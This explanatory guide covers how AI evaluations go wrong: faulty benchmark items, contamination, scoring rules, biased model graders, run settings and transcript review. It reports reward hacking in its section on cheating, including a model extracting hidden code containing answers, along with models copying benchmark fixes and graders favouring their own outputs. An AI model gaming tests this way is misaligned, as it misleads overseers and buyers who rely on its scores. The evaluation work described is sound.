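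The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI argue that one reviewer is too few, because in several cases only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter. They add that some answers come from contributors' own laboratory work, which a literature search would miss, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option. The first point is a good reason not to treat 29% as the error rate. The other two are hard to reconcile with the makers' own description of every solution as "unambiguous and easily verifiable". In a public test, it hardly matters whether the contributor was right if outside experts cannot verify the answer.

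In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Outside experts judged each question and answer, several models made eight attempts at each, and internal experts made the final decision. Only 668 questions passed unchanged. Two expert teams independently proposed corrections to questions that looked repairable. The group revised 1,143 questions and could not settle the other 689. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the revised benchmark, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer was wrong.

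The 689 questions are unresolved, and some of the faults Zhai and colleagues record are in the worked solutions, which play no part in grading, so the results don't show that three quarters of the exam is wrong. Zhai and colleagues also work for Alibaba, which builds models that compete on this exam, and they used models' answers as evidence when looking for errors. Any correction that brings the reference closer to the models' answers will raise scores, even if it is wrong. Still, even the exam makers' own figure of 15.4% would put the practical ceiling near 85%, so a model that scored 95% on the original questions would be reproducing some of the mistakes.

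### SWE-bench Verified and its replacement

SWE-bench gives a model real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects and asks it to fix the code. Hidden tests then check whether the fix works. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026 the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the slow progress.

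OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. The audit found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). Those 82 are 16.4% of the whole benchmark, which is a minimum because the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks.

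In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the model had no way to determine. One task's tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the task description did not include. For example, one task described a single bug, but its tests came from a code change that fixed three.

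If all 82 faulty tasks were impossible, no model could legitimately score above 83.6%, and the leading models were already close to that. But OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from a later release of the software. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro.

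OpenAI withdrew that recommendation after a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of those broken, while a separate review with five engineers per task put the number at 249. OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the benchmark was broken.

The best pass rate on those 731 tasks had reached 80.3%, or 587 tasks. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 were sound, so the leading model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete repair could pass. Copying may also have raised scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after some models copied solutions from the projects'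 commit histories. Faulty tasks can therefore raise a score as well as lower it, and an audit that starts with the tasks models failed will miss much of the increase.

### How contamination happens and how to test for it

Developers train models on huge amounts of web text, which may include the questions and answers from a public benchmark, along with forum posts about them. SWE-bench was especially exposed because every task came from a public project that had already published the fix. Contamination can also happen during the test if a model can search the web or, as with SWE-Bench Pro, read the project's history.

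The leaflet assistant's model can be trained on the leaflets, since the product is meant to provide the information in them, but it would be a problem if the training data included the 400 questions with their answers.

The most direct test for contamination is to write new questions. The same two pharmacists could write 200 more, following the same instructions and using leaflets from the same stock list. If the assistant scored 83% on the old questions and 74% on the new ones, the buyer should suspect contamination. But the new questions might just be harder, so it helps to run both sets on an older model that could not have seen either. Testing with new questions does not reveal which of the old ones leaked, and it stops being reliable once anyone publishes the new ones.

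Benchmark makers can instead hold back part of the original dataset and compare scores on the public and private parts. Humanity's Last Exam has a private set for this purpose. The comparison works best if the makers split the questions at random, since otherwise one part may be easier. It can't reveal a leak that affects both parts equally. Splitting SWE-bench in half, for example, would not have exposed its leak, because the repairs for both halves were already on the web.

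A canary string is a unique run of characters that a benchmark's makers put in its files. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. Testers can also ask a finished model to complete the string, and success suggests that the model has seen a file containing it. But the string is lost when someone copies a question into a blog post, translates it or rewords it. The method also relies on developers to do the filtering, which few outsiders can check.

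OpenAI tested whether models could reproduce the details of SWE-bench Verified tasks. It gave GPT-5 each task's description, solution and tests, and up to 15 turns to get the same details from another model. The targets were GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. One model rated how much each target revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away in the strongest cases. Gemini reproduced details of a task's description and the exact change to the code when given only the task's identification number. All three targets did something similar for at least some tasks.

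This is strong evidence that the models had seen those tasks, but it does not show how many points they gained as a result, and OpenAI published no estimate. A model can also benefit from a solution it can't recite, so one that reproduces nothing may still be contaminated.

Leaks through web search need a different check. Humanity's Last Exam looked for questions that a model answered correctly with a search tool and incorrectly without one, then removed those whose answers were easy to find. This barely changed models' scores. The check depends on which search tools the testers use, and it has to be repeated as people post more of the answers online.

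### Open or sealed?

FutureHouse, Zhai and colleagues, and OpenAI could find the errors in these benchmarks because they could read the items. If the exam had been entirely secret, everyone would have had to take its makers' word that the items were sound. The same openness also allowed developers to train on the questions, deliberately or not.

NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, which began in July 2026, tests models that developers volunteer, using data the developers have not seen. NIST keeps the data in a closed environment, applies the same metrics to every model and publishes the results. NIST says the first three tasks involve analysing images from quantum science, genomics and public safety. Organisations can also contribute their own data and learn how the leading models handle it without running an evaluation themselves.

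Sealing the data makes contamination much less likely, but it doesn't make three tasks representative of all the others. NIST warns readers not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks, though it hopes some generalisation will be possible once the programme has many more datasets. A hospital that wants to know how well a model reads X-rays would learn little from the model's score on images of quantum devices, even without contamination. Sealing also prevents outsiders from looking for wrong labels, so they have to trust NIST to find them.

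Public items suit research, where many people will use the dataset and some will find its faults. Sealed items are safer for a decision such as the leaflet buyer's, where a seller gains from a high score, provided that someone independent audits them. (Some items have to stay secret anyway because they contain dangerous information.) The buyer could commission its own questions, keep them from the seller, and have two outside pharmacists check every answer under a confidentiality agreement. It could then publish 20 of the questions as examples and never test with them again.

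## Choosing the metric and validating the grader

Even if outside pharmacists have checked the leaflet test and all 400 questions and reference answers are sound, the 83% result still depends on the scoring rule and on the language model that marked the answers.

The seller used accuracy, which fits a claim about the share of correct answers but is a poor guide when the cases that matter are rare. Suppose the buyer's test of whether the assistant declines to diagnose illnesses has 200 messages, of which 20 ask for a diagnosis. The assistant declines 25 messages, including 15 of those 20. It handles 185 messages correctly, so its accuracy is 92.5%, but an assistant that never declined anything would still score 90%.

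Precision is the share of flagged cases that deserved the flag, here 15 of 25, or 60%. The assistant turned away the other ten customers for no reason. Recall is the share of deserving cases that the system flagged, here 15 of 20, or 75%. The assistant attempted a diagnosis for the other five. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives the example of software that screens job applicants. An employer afraid of missing strong candidates would favour recall, and one that mainly wants to filter out unqualified people would favour precision. A report should give both, because an assistant that declined every message would have perfect recall.

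### One success or every success

AI systems often answer the same question differently on different attempts, so evaluators may allow several. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass^k, which *τ-bench* (2024) introduced for testing customer-service agents, is the chance that all k succeed. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in steps, using tools such as a booking database.) If every attempt at a task has the same chance of success, p, and the attempts are independent, then

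pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

The table shows what happens with a 70% chance of success and five attempts.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average success per attempt | 0.7 | 70% |
| At least one success in five | 1 − 0.3^5 | 99.8% |
| At least three successes in five | sum of the chances of three, four and five | 83.7% |
| Five successes in five | 0.7^5 | 16.8% |

A seller could truthfully advertise 99.8% for a system that gets all five attempts right only about one time in six. The higher figure is useful when there is a way to identify the successful attempt, as when a programmer runs tests on five proposed repairs. A customer who gets five different answers about a dose can't tell which is right. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents that must behave consistently. The leaflet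 buyer's claim is about one answer to one question, so the right metric is the average per attempt.

These formulas work for one task at a time. An evaluator can't put the average for a whole dataset into them, because a system that always solves 70% of the tasks and never solves the rest would score 70% on every rule in the table. Evaluators usually run each task n times, count the successes c, estimate the chance for that task, and then average over tasks. *τ-bench* estimates pass^k for a task as the number of ways to choose k attempts from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. With seven successes in ten attempts and k = 5, this gives 21/252, or 8.3%. Raising the observed 70% to the fifth power would give 16.8%. That method gives estimates that are too high on average, because a lucky set of attempts raises the fifth power by more than an equally unlucky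 set lowers it.

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of attempts and got 47.5% of the tasks right all 20 times. If it had had a 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would have got only about 0.03% of them right all 20 times, so its failures must be concentrated in particular tasks. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open model, solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once but only 10.9% every time.

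### Refusals, partial credit and weights

Suppose that of the 68 leaflet answers that did not pass, 20 were refusals and eight never arrived because the software timed out. If the seller left out those 28 questions, the score would be 332 out of 372, or 89.2%. The buyer's claim covers any question that the leaflet answers, so a refusal has to count as wrong. (On the diagnosis test, a refusal can be the correct answer.) An evaluator can reasonably rerun the timeouts if the test computer caused them, but they count as product failures if customers would experience them too. In either case, the report should include the number of refusals and missing answers and how they were scored.

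Partial credit also raises the total. The assistant failed 20 of the 40 questions that required combining two parts of a leaflet. If it found one of the two parts in 12 of those, half marks would add six points and bring the score to 84.5%. Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several components, because a support agent that identifies the problem but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails at once. This helps a developer who wants to see progress. But the buyer should insist on all-or-nothing grading, because a patient with kidney disease who gets the right dose without the warning may still come to harm. Li and colleagues also pass an attempt at their business tasks only if it meets every condition.

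Weighting a suite's parts differently can change which system ranks first. Li and colleagues' tasks are split roughly equally among five areas of business. Claude Opus 5 leads GPT-5.4 overall by 66.5% to 65.4%, a gap well within the margin of error, but GPT-5.4 leads on hotel and travel bookings by 68.1% to 50.0%. A travel company that counted the booking tasks twice would put GPT-5.4 ahead overall, by about 66% to 64%.

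An average can also hide an unacceptable failure. If the leaflet assistant scored 83% on the leaflet questions, 90% on misspelled drug names and 75% for recall on the diagnosis test, the plain average would be 82.7%. That looks like a pass even though the assistant tried to diagnose five people. The buyer should ask for the three results separately and set a requirement for each.

### What accuracy leaves out

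In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure what a single accuracy figure misses. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant problems from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent attempted every task five times. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random and changed the format of the data. They also asked the agents how confident they were in their results.

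They use "reliability" to describe the agent's behaviour, which is a broader sense than the repeatability of a measurement. Their 12 metrics cover consistency between attempts, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether the agent's confidence matches its success) and safety (how often and how badly it breaks rules). For consistency of outcome, they score each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful attempts. Four successes in five attempts give 0.36. Five successes and five failures both give 1, so the score means little unless accuracy is reported with it.

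Over the two years, accuracy rose a good deal, but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt, even with the temperature set to zero on the models that allow it. Most agents still performed well when tools failed, but some did noticeably worse when an instruction was reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

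The overall reliability score is an equally weighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues excluded safety because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have an excellent average. They acknowledge that the choice of metrics and weights is subjective. Two benchmarks, with one harness for each, are also weak evidence for a conclusion about the whole industry. The narrower finding, that a buyer can't tell from accuracy how an agent will behave on the next attempt, is much better supported and doesn't depend on the weights.

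The study also shows how grading errors can distort other metrics. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Accuracy and predictability were higher on the clean tasks than on the full set for almost every agent. Errors in the answer key can lower measured predictability because an agent that is confident and right gets marked wrong, which makes it look overconfident.

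In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), four of the researchers responded to NIST's request for comments on its draft guidance. The draft treats the number of attempts per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers want repeated attempts to be a basic requirement, with reports showing how results vary for each task. They also want claims to specify whether a person checks the output, since 90% accuracy may be enough for an assistant whose work is reviewed but too low for a system that acts alone. Five attempts at each leaflet question would produce 2,000 answers, which a language model could mark in an hour or so but would take pharmacists weeks.

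### Who or what marks the answers

Exact match is quick, cheap and repeatable, but it marks correct answers wrong if their form is unexpected. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. Among other problems, the grader had marked "96.12" wrong because the reference answer was "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after the company corrected the grading, dealt with faulty tasks and used a less restrictive harness. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 53 points came from each change.

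Program tests check what the system did. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, a program inspects the business's records after each attempt, accepts any route to the right result, and rejects wrong, missing or extra changes. An agent that tells the customer "your booking is changed" without changing it fails. The tests themselves can be flawed, as the audits of SWE-bench showed, and some systems find ways to pass a test without doing the task. Anthropic describes a case at METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, where the instructions were to reach a certain score but the grader required a higher one. Models that followed the instructions scored lower than models that ignored them.

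Human raters can judge things that no program can, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree with each other. Language models can grade much more free text than people can, though their grades may vary between runs and their mistakes often follow a pattern. Anthropic suggests having the model grade each quality separately and letting it answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide.

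### Checking the grader against people

The network advises validating a model grader against human judgements on a representative sample. For the leaflet test, the buyer could draw 250 of the 400 answers at random and give them to two pharmacists, who mark each one against the leaflet without seeing the grader's verdict. A third pharmacist settles disagreements. Suppose this is the outcome.

| | Pharmacists: correct | Pharmacists: wrong | Total |
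|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes the answer | 196 | 10 | 206 |
| Grader fails the answer | 4 | 40 | 44 |
| Total | 200 | 50 | 250 |

The grader agrees with the pharmacists on 236 of 250 answers, or 94.4%. That sounds excellent, but a grader that passed everything without reading it would agree on 80%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

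Chance agreement is how often the two would agree if each kept its own pass rate but assigned passes at random. Here it is 0.8 × 0.824 + 0.2 × 0.176, or 69.4%, so kappa is 0.82. The grader that passed everything would get 0. The evaluator should also calculate kappa for the two pharmacists before the third one steps in. If those two often disagree, the marking rules are probably too vague for anyone to apply.

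A single agreement figure, even a corrected one, does not show which kind of mistake the grader makes. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that it passes, here 196 of 200, or 98%. Specificity is the share of wrong answers that it fails, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Li and colleagues had language models check whether their simulated customers stuck to the facts they had been given. Human reviewers largely confirmed the "yes" verdicts but were much less likely to confirm the "no" verdicts.

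### Known biases of model graders

Graders can respond to things other than quality. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) lists several that researchers have documented, including the answers' order, length and emotional tone. Graders also tend to prefer their own output.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) measured this last bias on medical questions. Eight models from four developers each answered 620 questions that American doctors had asked while treating patients. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, in random order and without being told which model wrote each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models did (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). All eight models favoured their own answers, with or without a list of criteria. Telling them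 which model had written each answer slightly reduced the bias. In simulated consultations with patients, the bias was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 positions.

Because all the models ranked the same answers, a model could not earn a high bias score just by writing better ones. But the study compared each model's ranking only with those of other models, not with doctors' rankings, so it can't show which was closest to the truth. Checking an answer against a leaflet is a stricter task than ranking, so it may leave less room for self-preference. However, Ansari and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Pombal and colleagues that found self-preference even when graders applied objective yes-or-no criteria. They also cite an experiment in which some graders gave long answers high scores even after the researchers had matched those answers with unrelated questions.

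The seller should therefore not use the assistant's underlying model as the grader. A different model from the same developer may also be too similar, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that graders favour any model that behaves like them. Using several graders from different developers helps, although they may all favour long answers. The pharmacists' sample is still necessary because it can reveal a bias that nobody thought to look for.

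### Correcting the score

Once the evaluator knows the grader's error rates, they can correct for them. The grader passes most of the correct answers and some of the wrong ones, so

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders. For the leaflet test, the calculation is (0.83 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.63 / 0.78, or 80.8%, which is about 323 correct answers instead of 332. The grader passed about 15 wrong answers and failed about six correct ones.

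The assistant still barely clears 80%, and the result depends heavily on how often the grader passes wrong answers. If the grader passes 30% of them instead of 20%, the corrected score is 77.9%. The pharmacists saw only 50 wrong answers, so an error of that size is quite possible, and the confidence interval has to allow for it.

A grader with these error rates scores weaker systems too high and stronger ones too low. Lee and colleagues show that the bias changes direction at a true rate of (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), which is about 91% here. The grader also shrinks differences between systems, so a true gap of ten points would appear as 7.8.

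### When the correction fails

The formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes wrong answers as often as correct ones. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error. If J is 0.1, a chance difference of one percentage point in the observed rate moves the corrected rate by ten points. At J = 0 the formula is undefined, and below 0 the grader is worse than guessing. A corrected rate below 0% or above 100% suggests that the error rates don't fit the data, though chance can also produce one.

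The correction also assumes that the grader's error rates on correct and wrong answers are the same in the test as in the marked sample. The share of correct answers can differ between the two without causing bias, which Lee and colleagues consider an advantage over other formulas. But if the pharmacists had marked only single-fact questions, and the grader is worse at spotting a missing kidney warning, the specificity of 80% would be too high for the full test. The pharmacists' own mistakes also affect the corrected result, since the method treats their verdicts as the truth.

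Comparisons between systems are especially easy to get wrong because the grader's error rates can differ from one system to another. Suppose a rival assistant writes longer, more confident answers, and the grader passes 84% of them. If we correct that score using the grader's error rates on the first assistant's answers, the rival gets 82.1%, which puts it ahead. But if the grader passes 35% of the rival's wrong answers, the correct figure is (0.84 − 0.35) / (0.98 − 0.35), or 77.8%, and the rival fails.

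Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this kind when comparing Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points better, but Mistral Large, acting as grader, scored it 12.7 points worse. Correcting both scores with shared error rates widened this false deficit to 33.0 points, with a confidence interval entirely below zero. Mistral's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. A second grader, Gemma 4 31B, also wrongly scored Gemma 3 below Qwen, so an evaluator can't assume that a grader's errors will favour models from its own family.

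The network advises evaluators to use the same grader for every system they compare. That is sensible, but Fiedler's result shows that the same grader can be much less accurate for one system than for another, so each system needs its own marked sample. The evaluator can also use this sample for a simpler correction, the basic form of prediction-powered inference. The evaluator subtracts the pharmacists' pass rate on the sample from the grader's, then subtracts the difference from the full score. In the leaflet example, the grader passed 82.4% of the sample and the pharmacists passed 80.0%, so the full score falls from 83.0% to 80.6%. In the biology comparison, a refined version of this method correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of the lead, about 14.9 points, was roughly three times too large. Fiedler advises evaluators to report sensitivity, specificity and J for each system, and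 to make a weaker claim when these are poor instead of picking the correction with the most convenient result.

Sometimes it is better not to use a model grader. Lee and colleagues asked when a fixed number of human verdicts gives a more precise result if used to correct a model grader than if used to estimate the score directly. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, none of the seven graders they tested was accurate enough to make the correction worthwhile. On an easier benchmark, even a small, cheap grader was accurate enough, but correction helps only when there are far more answers than people could mark. The leaflet test has 400 short answers, and the pharmacists have already marked 250 of them, so the buyer should pay them to mark the other 150.

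## Recording how the system was run and reading the transcripts

Suppose the pharmacists mark all 400 leaflet answers and find 323 correct, or 80.75%. The seller reports this score under the assistant's product name. That name covers a language model, its instructions, the software around it and a dozen settings, and the seller can change any of them while keeping the name.

The names of general-purpose models are also inexact. Before launching GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, two versions. One was representative of the launch model, and the other refused fewer requests about cybersecurity. A score from either could appear in a table under "GPT-5.5". Models can also change after release. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a later model, OpenAI warns that its comparison scores for older models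 may come from newer versions than the ones it tested at launch.

A configuration error can also make a score wrong or prevent a check. OpenAI published the Astra card on September 3 and revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a set of health-advice tests, on September 22 because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. AISI could not check whether GPT-5.5's final safeguards worked because the version it received had a configuration problem.

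### The settings to record

Most of the entries below appear in OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which advises outside evaluators. The harness is the set of prompts, tools, memory and control code that testers use to run a model. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes.

| Setting | Leaflet test | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
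| Model version | Release of 14 May 2026 | An update can change the answers but not the product's name |
| Reasoning setting | Medium | More reasoning may help with questions that combine two parts of a leaflet |
| System prompt (standing instructions) | Full text attached | "If unsure, tell the customer to ask a pharmacist" would produce more refusals |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.3, at most 500 tokens per answer | A shorter limit could cut off a warning at the end |
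| Harness | Seller's own, version 3.2, which supplies the whole leaflet | If it supplied only the first few pages, the assistant would miss later sections |
| Tools | A file reader for opening leaflets, no web access | With web access, the assistant could answer from another source |
| Safeguards | The same filter that customers will have | Turning it off would remove some refusals |
| Token and time budget | 20,000 tokens and 60 seconds per question | A tighter limit would cause more timeouts |
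| Number of attempts | One | Keeping the best of several would raise the score |
| Code version | Identifier of the exact test and grading code | A repair to the code can change the score for identical answers |

The evaluator should take these entries from the software's logs, because a setting that nobody chose still has a default value, which the developer can change between tests. The buyer can then write the logged values into the contract. Otherwise the seller could test the system at the highest reasoning setting and deliver it at a cheaper one.

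### Matching the set-up to the claim

The right settings depend on what the evaluator wants to show. OpenAI separates three kinds of claim that evaluators often mix up.

The first is whether a system can do the task at all when skilled people try to get the best out of it. Evaluators call this effort "elicitation". It requires the best harness, tools and budget that a capable user would plausibly have, because a weak set-up can hide an ability. For example, GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's simulated cyberattacks when the harness used compaction, which preserves the important context as a long task goes on.

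Elicitation can also go too far if testers keep adjusting the harness until it suits the test questions. METR avoids this by tuning on a separate, smaller set of tasks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its staff choose a harness and fix spurious failures on that set, then run the model six times on each task in the main set.

A claim that one system outperforms another requires a controlled comparison, with the same tasks, scoring and budget for both. The evaluator can use one harness for every system or a fixed set of harnesses chosen in advance. When METR added tasks and moved to new testing software, it re-ran models on the new setup so that the effects of these changes would not be mistaken for progress in AI. For some comparisons, AISI has kept a simple harness and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, even though it knows that both make the models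 look less capable than they are.

A shared harness may favor some models over others. OpenAI suggests its own open-source coding harness, Codex CLI, as one option for comparing coding agents. This may be convenient, but a developer's models could well work best in the developer's own harness. Repeating the comparison in several harnesses would show whether the ranking depends on the harness.

The remaining claim is that safeguards are strong enough to stop misuse. Testing it requires testers whose skills and resources match those of the attackers in the claim. If the claim concerns experts with time and good tools, a test by people typing simple requests supports only a much weaker claim. If the testers have far more resources than any real attacker would, the test makes the danger look greater than it is. The report should therefore state which safeguards were on, who attacked them and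 how much effort they spent.

Evaluators sometimes lower a system's safeguards to measure its underlying ability. OpenAI (2026) points out that such tests do not show how the public product normally behaves. A headline that doesn't mention the lowered safeguards can badly mislead readers.

The leaflet buyer wants to know how the product will perform in ordinary use, a claim that none of these descriptions fits very well. The test should therefore use the configuration that customers will get. With ten minutes and ten attempts per question, the assistant might score higher, and the seller could honestly call that its strongest performance. But the buyer would learn little from that score about a product that has to answer within a minute.

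### How the budget changes the score

The token budget can greatly affect the result. OpenAI reports that when AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens in simulated attacks on computer networks, performance improved by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens.

A score that is still rising with the budget is a lower bound on what the model can do. Any task that it solves within 10 million tokens also counts as solved under a limit of 100 million. When the limit stops a run, the model fails that task, even if it would have finished with more tokens. The score therefore shows how much the model managed with that harness and budget, and its maximum could be higher. (This assumes that the successes are genuine and ignores chance, which can push any measured score up or down.)

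Token limits lower scores most on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared the tokens agents needed with the time skilled people needed for the same cybersecurity and software tasks. The two rose together, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. One simulated attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

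AISI also estimated each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, that the model can complete with a given chance of success. For the strongest models, the horizon at an 80% chance of success rose from about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. Estimates of how fast AI is improving therefore also depend on the token limit.

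In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each equal gain required a larger increase in tokens than the last. If each doubling added three points, going from 10 million to 100 million tokens, or about 3.3 doublings, would add about ten points. Adding another ten would require a budget of a billion tokens.

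Irregular has proposed judging whether a task is affordable by its cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average. If a model succeeded in 5 of 100 such runs, each success would cost $200. Many criminals could afford that, so a 5% success rate is less reassuring than it sounds.

A larger token budget does not always help. On HealthBench, every model AISI tested stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its work, for instance by running its code, and help little when feedback is weak or absent. The leaflet assistant answers short questions from a printed text, so it is probably closer to HealthBench than to a 20-hour cyberattack. The buyer can check by rerunning 50 of the questions with double the budget. If the score hardly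 changes, the original budget was probably large enough.

### When the system cheats

Evaluators need the transcripts to see how the system obtained its score. Transcripts record the instructions, the system's actions and replies, and its written reasoning where the developer makes that available. Evaluators can look in them for reward hacking, in which the system raises its score through a shortcut instead of doing the work the test was meant to measure. Contamination also raises the score, but a model that has memorised an answer may leave no sign of it in the transcript.

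METR looks for reward hacking with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change their scores. The effect can be large. According to OpenAI, METR's first estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon was about 13 hours, and it fell to about 6 hours once METR's reviewers had excluded successes that came from reward hacking. (METR's headline horizons use a 50% chance of success, so they are not comparable with AISI's.)

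METR (2026) detected more cheating in a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways and considered none of the results a robust measurement.

The leaflet test could have the same problem. Suppose the harness kept the reference answers in a folder that the assistant could open with its file reader, and the transcripts show that the assistant opened the folder before giving seven of its 323 correct answers.

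| Treatment of runs with cheating | Leaflet score | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Count as successes | 323 of 400, or 80.75% | Over 270 hours |
| Count as failures | 316 of 400, or 79.0% | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) |
| Discard | 316 of 393, or 80.4% | 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400) |

The buyer requires 80%, so the assistant passes under two of these treatments and fails under the other. Counting the runs as successes is the hardest to defend, because customers will not have a folder of reference answers. Counting them as failures, which is METR's standard practice, means the system gains nothing by cheating, but it may understate the system's ability, since it might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Discarding the runs can also bias the result, because it removes whichever tasks the system cheated on. For GPT-5.6 Sol, that left METR with no data on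 several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

If there is time, the best remedy is to close the loophole and rerun the affected tasks. The seller could move the reference answers out of the system's reach and repeat the seven questions. If the pharmacists judged five of the new answers correct, the total would be 321, or 80.25%, one answer above the requirement. The report should also give the original count, the number of runs that changed, and the reason.

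Reviewers can miss a well-hidden shortcut, so the corrected score may still be too high. METR believes that the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks affect the amount of cheating, which is another reason to keep the full text of both.

### When the system refuses or the test breaks

On a test of ability, refusals lower the score because the system gets no credit for tasks it could have done. A program or a second language model can search the transcripts for refusals, but a person should check a sample, since some replies are polite half-answers that a search for "I can't help" would miss.

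The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* shows how much a score can depend on how refusals are counted. On 60 multiple-choice questions about practical problems in biology laboratories, the model answered 38 correctly, or 63.33%. OpenAI then counted every refusal and every deliberately incomplete answer as a success, which raised the result to 54 out of 60, or 90.00%. The threshold was 80%, based on the answers of human experts. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, excludes refused questions when calculating the model's accuracy on its own tests. Excluding the 16 refused or incomplete answers here would give 38 out of 44, or 86.4%.

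Each figure depends on an assumption about the 16 missing answers. The lowest would be right if the model could not have answered any of those questions correctly, and the highest if it could have answered them all correctly. SecureBio's method assumes that the model would have done as well on the questions it refused as on those it answered. OpenAI's choice is sensible for a dangerous ability, because overestimating it is safer, but would make no sense for the leaflet buyer, whose customers get nothing from a refusal.

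Testing a version of the model that does not refuse makes it much easier to tell whether a low score reflects refusal or a lack of ability. OpenAI used such "helpful-only" versions for its tests of the most dangerous biological abilities. Outsiders can do this only if the developer gives them access. Evaluators must state in the report which version produced the score.

A broken environment usually lowers the score too, for example when a file is missing, a tool stops responding, or the task is impossible in the test set-up. Typical signs are several systems failing at the same step and error messages unrelated to the task. The evaluator can confirm the fault by having a person attempt the task or by running a known correct solution in the environment. The evaluator should then repair the task and rerun it for every system in the comparison, or remove it for all of them. Repairing and rerunning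 it only for a favoured system would give that system an extra chance.

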